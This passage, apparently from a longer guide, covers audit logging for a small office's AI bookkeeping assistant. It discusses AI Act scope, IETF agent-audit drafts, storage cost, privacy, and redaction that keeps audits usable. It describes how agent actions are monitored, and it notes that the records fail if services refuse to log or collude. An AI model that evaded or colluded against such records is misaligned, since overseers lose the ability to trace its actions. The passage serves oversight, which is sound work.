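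Location also affects whether the AI Act applies. The bookkeeper pays in pounds, so her office may well be in the UK. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers deployers outside the Union only where someone uses the system's output inside it.

The office's legal duties could change as the assistant grows. If the bookkeeper added a tool that ranked job applicants, the office might take on the duties that apply to high-risk systems, even if the model and the rest of the system stayed the same. Before adding a part, she should therefore check whether it would have the assistant make a new kind of decision about people. An office that had its own assistant built could count as both its provider and its deployer.

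Complying with the Act wouldn't guarantee an answer about Arden. Article 12 doesn't specifically mention the source of a stored fact, so a log like the one above might comply. But the exercise would help a deployer prove that its logs are usable. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often can't show that these cover a particular AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs.

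### Standards still in draft

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published drafts on agent auditing, but they are works in progress. The current version of Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is dated 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027. It names another draft, Verifiable Agent Conversations, as the main candidate for recording what users and agents say to each other. The exact record formats, the method of passing identifiers between companies, and a search tool for auditors are proposals for later work, and the field names in the examples are placeholders. A supplier that claims to follow "the IETF standard for agent auditing" is therefore overstating what exists.

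The design could eventually help with external tool servers. Each service would record the request it received and what it did, so an auditor could compare the service's record with the agent's. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this fails if a service refuses to keep records or if all the parties collude.

### The cost of keeping records

Storage should be cheap for a small office. If each of the assistant's 1,200 daily actions produces 2 kilobytes of named fields, that comes to about 0.9 gigabytes a year. If the software also saves the full input to each step, at 80 kilobytes each, the total is about 35 gigabytes, which still fits on an ordinary laptop. An agent that works from screenshots would need much more.

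Personal data is the harder problem, because the assistant's inputs may include customers' addresses, employees' wages and private correspondence, and every extra copy could be stolen or misused. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that complete records can conflict with the EU data protection principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary, and they don't establish which privacy measures would preserve enough detail for an audit. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that even a trace identifier, if shared across services, lets those services link a user's activities, and they suggest a different identifier for each service where possible.

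Redaction, which removes sensitive details from a record, can also remove what an audit needs. Suppose the office's software replaces every bank account number in the log with "REMOVED". All eight steps of the Arden payment could still be in the log, and the coverage rate could be 100%. But the auditor couldn't tell that the account was new, or that the number in the memory graph matched the one in the payment draft.

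The software could instead give each account number a consistent label. Arden's earlier payments would go to "account 3" and the 2 April payment to "account 17". An auditor could see the change without seeing either number, and the accountant could keep the list that connects labels to numbers. The bookkeeper should run the exercise on the redacted records before anyone deletes the originals.

She also has to decide when to delete records. A six-month limit would delete the 14 March entry in mid-September, but the account number could stay in the memory graph for years. She should therefore keep the record of a fact's source for as long as the fact can affect a payment, plus enough time for someone to notice a mistake. She can delete most of the other text the mail subagent read that morning much sooner.
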